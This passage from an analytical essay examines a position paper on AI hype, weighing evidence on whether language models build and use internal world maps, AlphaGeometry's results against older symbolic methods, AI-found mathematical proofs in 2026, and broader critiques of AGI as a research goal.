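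The contrast between "superficial statistics" and a "world model" may be misleading. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), map-like patterns arise because how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places. The theory's proofs cover word vectors, and its predictions also hold in LLMs. A map learned from these statistics is still a map, since a surveyor also builds maps from distances. Whether the model uses the map matters more than how the model learned it.

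### Does the model use its map?

Marcus published a suggestion from the computer scientist Ernest Davis for how to find out. The probe had placed several North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, so Davis proposed asking the model how far one of them was from a correctly placed city. If the model used those positions, its answer should be wrong, but Davis bet that it wouldn't be. But the misplacement could be the probe's error, so a correct answer would not settle the question.

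Researchers have more direct controls, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two. One gives words random labels to see how well a probe can do by memorising them. The other deletes the direction in the latent representations that a probe reads, then checks whether the model gets worse at its task. If it doesn't, the representations may have contained the information without the model using it.

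Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2 whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set the activation to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a work had appeared. This is modest evidence that the model uses this information, since they showed the effect for only one song, one film and one book.

Chen and colleagues later shifted a model's latent representations of cities away from the values that matched the correct coordinates, as Williams recounts in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). The model then became significantly worse at naming the country each city was in. Because the model only had to name a country, the result is better evidence that it uses coarse geography than that it uses a detailed map.

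*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in language models by swapping latent representations between versions of a problem. The models' answers moved towards the location implied by the swapped representations, so the models were using them. But the representations were fragile and short-lived, and different spatial tasks relied on largely separate ones, so the models were far from having one general map they could use for any purpose.

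The most detailed evidence that a model uses an internal map comes from a much narrower system. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network trained only to predict the turns of simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues had earlier found that the network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its output was jumbled, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real one.

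Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represented the intersections almost perfectly. To see whether the network used these representations, they edited its latent representation partway through a ride, subtracting the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and adding the pattern for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next move was correct for the new intersection, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with patterns for random intersections. This is strong evidence that the network uses the patterns, because editing a pattern that played no part in choosing the move could not redirect the taxi.

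The errors arose because the network packs its patterns for thousands of intersections so closely together that they can interfere with one another, especially late in a long ride and far from the destination. The network then misidentifies its position on an accurate map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. The mistakes were therefore poor evidence that the network had no map, and a successful probe would also have been poor evidence that it used one.

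This is a serious reply to anyone who dismisses internal maps as mere correlation, but it has limits. Manhattan's intersections are a small, fixed world compared with what an LLM reads about. Beckmann and colleagues could also predict latitude and longitude from the patterns with an *R*² of .988, which is their result most like Gurnee and Tegmark's original map. This showed that the patterns contained the coordinates, but did not establish that the network used them.

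### From use to understanding

Whether using a map amounts to understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means, which Altmeyer and colleagues never define. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping how things connect, and distinguish three levels: forming concepts, linking them into facts about the world, and finding principles that unify many facts. They argue that LLMs have internal structures capable of supporting all three, alongside cruder shortcuts.

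Their main example of a concept is a pattern that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. The inflation probe lacked this specificity. When the researchers amplified the pattern, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but the model's false description of itself is poor evidence that it understands the world.

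Someone who thinks understanding requires experience of the world, or reliable reasoning in unfamiliar situations, can accept all these findings and still deny that LLMs understand. Altmeyer and colleagues are right that a probe alone cannot establish whether a model understands. But Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to think a model can understand in some respects but not others. The parrot test makes this harder to see because it offers only a choice between a parrot and something more.

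The position paper also links Gurnee and Tegmark's study to a stronger claim than they made. They claimed to have found a world model, which they regarded as one ingredient of something larger, not as AGI. Altmeyer and colleagues present the study as part of a wider culture in which striking results feed claims about general intelligence. That may be a fair description of the culture, but the position paper's experiments test what researchers can infer from a probe. A paper about overclaiming would have been stronger if it had targeted a study that claimed AGI.

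## How did Liem respond to the ChatGPT boom, and has later progress answered her?

Altmeyer and colleagues wrote their position paper during the boom that followed ChatGPT's release. Liem had already commented on the chatbot, more mildly than the paper's title might suggest. Van den Beukel reports that at the March 2023 panel in Amsterdam, someone in the audience mentioned that a university had used ChatGPT for a press statement about a campus shooting in Michigan, and asked whether a ban would be better. "I wouldn't be in favor of banning the tool," Liem replied, because it can help include people who have trouble writing. In her two-sentence quoted comment, she discussed what ChatGPT is good for and made no claim about what it understands.

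That November, in the abstract for her TU/e lecture, she asked when generative AI really changes things and when optimism about it "may be overblown or wrongly scoped". Wrongly scoped optimism is easier to miss, because someone can judge correctly how well a chatbot writes and still misjudge what that makes it fit for. For example, a chatbot's fluent prose can help a person who struggles to write letters, but fluency is a poor reason to trust the facts in them.

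By July 2025 Liem was worried about her own profession. She told ict-research.nl that computer scientists used to see themselves as Calimero, the cartoon bird who complains that others overlook him because he is small. She said they had suddenly become Superman, and should use their powers well and "be mindful of hubris". She was advising Dutch academics about their place in society, not assessing any particular model.

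The Dutch site Netkwesties reported on Liem again on 12 October 2026. Drimble's *AI is subjectief en het verleden bepaalt de toekomst* (2026) reproduces the headline, a quotation saying that AI is subjective, that the past determines the future and that people should be alert to this. According to the opening lines, a human plays Chopin with feeling and a computer does not, with or without AI. The headline fits systems that screen job applicants, because their labels come from past decisions. It is too strong for AI in general, since a model trained on old material can still produce something new. The remark about Chopin could mean that a computer feels nothing or that listeners can hear the difference, and a blind listening test could settle only the second claim.

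### Why hype takes hold

Altmeyer and colleagues blame a combination of money, academic incentives and ordinary human psychology. They wrote that ChatGPT had cleared nearly $1 billion within months of its release, a small but awkward error in a paper about inflated claims. The headline of the Bloomberg article they cite was about OpenAI nearing $1 billion in annual sales, which is a yearly pace and not money already earned.

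Their account of academic incentives is more persuasive. Researchers publish so much on AI that nobody can keep up, and social media influencers now affect which papers people find and cite. Leading conferences favour novelty and high performance, so a researcher competing for attention has a reason to oversell. Larger training sets also make it harder to tell whether a model has memorised an answer.

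Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to things that are not human. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched simple shapes move and described them as characters in a story. Altmeyer and colleagues draw on a later theory by Nicholas Epley and others, which gives three reasons why people do this. Human experience is the most readily available explanation, lonely people look for company, and people want to feel competent in dealing with their surroundings. The third reason matters most for AI. Someone facing an opaque system can predict it a little better by imagining a person inside. Experts are also under pressure to look competent.

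Expectations can even change how well people perform. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kloft and others in which participants did better at a task when they wrongly believed an AI was helping them. Describing the AI negatively did not remove the effect. So when users say an AI tool has made them more productive, the improvement may be real but come from their expectations rather than the tool.

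Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, does its damage when researchers ask only whether a result fits their claim. They also need to ask how likely the result would be if the claim were false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

*P*(result | claim true) / *P*(result | claim false)

A test is severe when a false claim would probably fail it. Suppose a model that understands economics would pass some test 95% of the time, and a model that doesn't would pass 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model understands economics by only about 1.06. If the model that doesn't understand economics would pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 19.

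The choice of score can also make gradual progress look sudden. Altmeyer and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. For example, a model might have to get all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit, *p*, rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer, *p*⁵, jumps from 3% to 59%. That jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer.

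This psychology explains how researchers could come to believe an inflated claim, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is inflated. Most of it concerns people in general, and Altmeyer and colleagues extend it to AI experts by argument, without measuring how biased those experts are. Critics can be biased too. Someone who has publicly called language models parrots also has a belief to protect, and choosing test sentences by hand, as Altmeyer and colleagues did for their bird experiment, leaves room for that bias to affect the result. They admit that academics are not free of these biases.

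### What they would change

Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to treat AGI as a hypothesis that its supporters have to prove. Their null hypothesis is that a model's output reflects only an algorithm that has absorbed qualities of its training data. They say researchers should put stronger claims to severe tests, discuss their own biases when they interpret results, and define "intelligence" and "AGI" more precisely. They also recommend agreeing on measurements in public, with independent reviewers and outside auditors, and red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to break one another's claims.

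Altmeyer and colleagues put the burden of proof in the right place, but their null hypothesis doesn't work as worded. Everything a trained model produces comes from an algorithm that has integrated qualities of its data, so no result could reject the hypothesis. Even a model that did everything people mean by AGI would be consistent with it. They themselves object to unfalsifiable claims. Narrower explanations that researchers can test would serve them better: the answer was in the training data, the model exploited a flaw in the test, or a person did the difficult part.

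These proposals draw on four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share their findings, keep self-interest out of their work, and withhold judgement until others have examined the claim with detachment. Merton called the last norm organised scepticism, and Altmeyer and colleagues want the AI field to make room for it. The first norm also protects companies, because a commercial motive is a reason to check a result but not to reject it.

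Liem and Demetriou's most ambitious proposal, in *Treat societally impactful scientific insights as open-source software artifacts* (2023), is to replace authorship with contributorship, which means recording what each person did. They start from how programmers share code. A version control system such as Git records who changed what and when. The working program sits on a main branch, contributors try out changes on other branches, and reviewers check each change before it joins the main one.

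Liem and Demetriou would organise empirical research in the same way. The main branch would hold the current consensus, and other branches would hold work in progress, including studies that found nothing, which researchers now tend to leave unpublished. Reviewers would check small parts as the work progressed, which helps when no single reviewer has the expertise to judge a whole interdisciplinary paper. A paper would be like a numbered software release, a fixed version that others can cite while work continues. Correcting it would then be routine, whereas a scientist who admits a mistake today may fear a retraction.

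Their example of outsiders joining such an effort is Many Labs, a series of projects in which psychologists at many institutions repeated well-known experiments. In the first, published in 2014, researchers tested 13 effects on 36 groups of participants and consistently reproduced ten. Bad luck might explain one laboratory's failure to reproduce an effect, but it is a much less plausible explanation when dozens of groups follow the same instructions.

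The comparison with software is weakest on testing, the area Liem knows best. A programmer can run automated tests to see whether a change has broken something, but there is usually no equivalent test for a scientific conclusion. Somebody would also have to decide what belongs on the main branch. Liem and Demetriou acknowledge that university researchers often lack the computing power and data to reproduce results from large companies, and better version control won't provide either.

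Mathematics comes closer to what they describe. Mathlib is a large, open-source library of mathematics written for the proof-checking language Lean. Its maintainers review each contribution, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Mathematics is also where AI has since made some of its most striking advances.

### AlphaGeometry and the older programs

In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Altmeyer and colleagues used it as an example of overclaiming. They said DeepMind had called it a milestone towards AGI, even though work of this kind dated from the 1950s and logic programs had proved "100% accurate" on all the theorems of Euclidean geometry. Their source was a LinkedIn post by the computer scientist Hector Zenil. DeepMind's announcement was vaguer than they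 suggest. It described solving Olympiad geometry problems as a milestone in mathematical reasoning on the path to more general AI.

The 100% figure is based on a theorem. By 1948 the logician Alfred Tarski had found a procedure that can, in principle, decide whether any statement in elementary geometry is true. But the time it needs can grow enormously with the size of the problem, so the answer may come too late to be useful.

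AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to the given facts and derives everything it can. If this doesn't produce a proof, the language model generates an extra point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again. DeepMind trained the language model on 100 million computer-generated examples, without human proofs.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues then tried Wu's method on the same problems, and reported the results in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry* (2024). The method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun developed in the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether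 the conclusion follows from them.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, according to Trinh and colleagues | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, according to Sinha and colleagues | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Symbolic engine and Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

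Altmeyer and colleagues were right that older methods deserved more credit. Sinha and colleagues combined the symbolic engine with Wu's method and solved 21 of the 30 problems without a language model, allowing only five minutes for each on an ordinary laptop. But nine problems remained unsolved, so in practice these methods fell well short of 100%. Adding AlphaGeometry's language model raised the total to 27, compared with the 25.9 that an average Olympiad gold medallist would solve.

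The conclusion that AlphaGeometry was far from AGI still holds, for a simpler reason. It solved only geometry problems, and only after people had translated each one into a special formal language. Beating every older method on all 30 problems would not show that a program could solve other kinds of problems.

### Proofs that nobody had

The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to play down. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed a day later. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

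On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space, under certain standard conditions, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model constructed a transformation that doesn't. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

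These results establish that the theorems are true and that AI systems can find proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. The test of the second claim is about as severe as possible, because no answer was known and a system that could only repeat known answers would almost certainly have failed. The scoring is also far better than in most benchmarks, since Lean checks every step and a proof can't pass just by sounding plausible.

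The proofs show that the parrot comparison is wrong if it means that language models can only recycle what people have already written. Altmeyer and colleagues did not set such a limit on what AI could do, so the proofs don't refute a prediction of theirs. But the proofs do expose a problem with their null hypothesis, because algorithms that had integrated qualities of their training data still produced new mathematics.

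One of the paper's footnotes has aged less well. In it, Altmeyer and colleagues asked whether the promise of AI lay in general intelligence or in general-purpose tools, and remarked that nobody wonders whether a Swiss army knife is intelligent. The distinction is still useful, because a tool can do many things without being intelligent. But the comparison is weaker now that AI systems have worked out things their users didn't know, which a knife can't do.

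Two theorems are weak evidence for the separate claim of general intelligence. AGI, even loosely defined, has to cover many kinds of task, and these proofs belong to one branch of mathematics. A specialised system might have found them, so a severe test of AGI would have to cover a much wider range of tasks. A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems the models attempted without success. In November 2026, Hong tested leading models on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard for employees. Those were public models, and Anthropic's proof came from an internal one, so the comparison is loose, but it is still a reason not to infer competence at office work from success in mathematics.

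Anthropic's paper is signed by its model, Claude. That may invite the anthropomorphism Altmeyer and colleagues warn about, but leaving the model out would hide where the argument came from. A contributor statement of the kind Liem and Demetriou favour would be more informative than any signature, because it could record who chose the problem, how many attempts the model made, what help it had and who checked the result.

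### Critics with other targets

Better evidence would in principle satisfy Altmeyer and colleagues, but not Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a poor goal even for researchers who test their claims properly. People disagree about what the term means and what is worth building, and a single goal hides both disagreements. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues want researchers to pursue several goals at once, each more specific than AGI, and to involve more people in choosing them. Defining AGI more precisely, as the 2024 paper recommends, would help with measurement but would not make AGI worth pursuing. But a vague ambition can still produce specific benefits, and companies that openly pursue AGI have just solved two problems that mathematicians cared about.

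Others object to how AI has entered universities, and their objections don't depend on whether chatbots work well. Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, compare AI companies' influence on academia with that of the tobacco and petroleum industries. They also think that phrases such as "generative AI" hinder scholarly discussion. Their complaint is partly about consent. In Universiteit Leiden's announcement of a seminar of the same title (2026), they point out that software updates arrive with chatbots included and that staff and students had no say in it.

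An open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), called on Dutch universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), a reply published two weeks later, agreed that universities should think about teaching values and scientific integrity, but denied that using AI stops people from being independent or transparent. Liem did not co-write Guest and colleagues' paper, which has 18 authors. Her 2023 remark about people who have trouble writing supports keeping ChatGPT available, but it doesn't settle which contracts universities should sign.

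The linguist Hagen Blix, who wrote the 2025 book *Why We Fear AI* with Ingeborg Glimmer, thinks attacking hype misses the more important question of whom AI serves. An employer can use a mediocre system to hold down wages or deskill a job, so showing that the system is mediocre won't protect the workers. A better system may even strengthen the employer's position. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the harm to end when the hype does. But whether a system works still matters to the people it affects. An applicant rejected by a faulty algorithm, for example, can challenge the decision by showing that the score doesn't measure ability to do the job.
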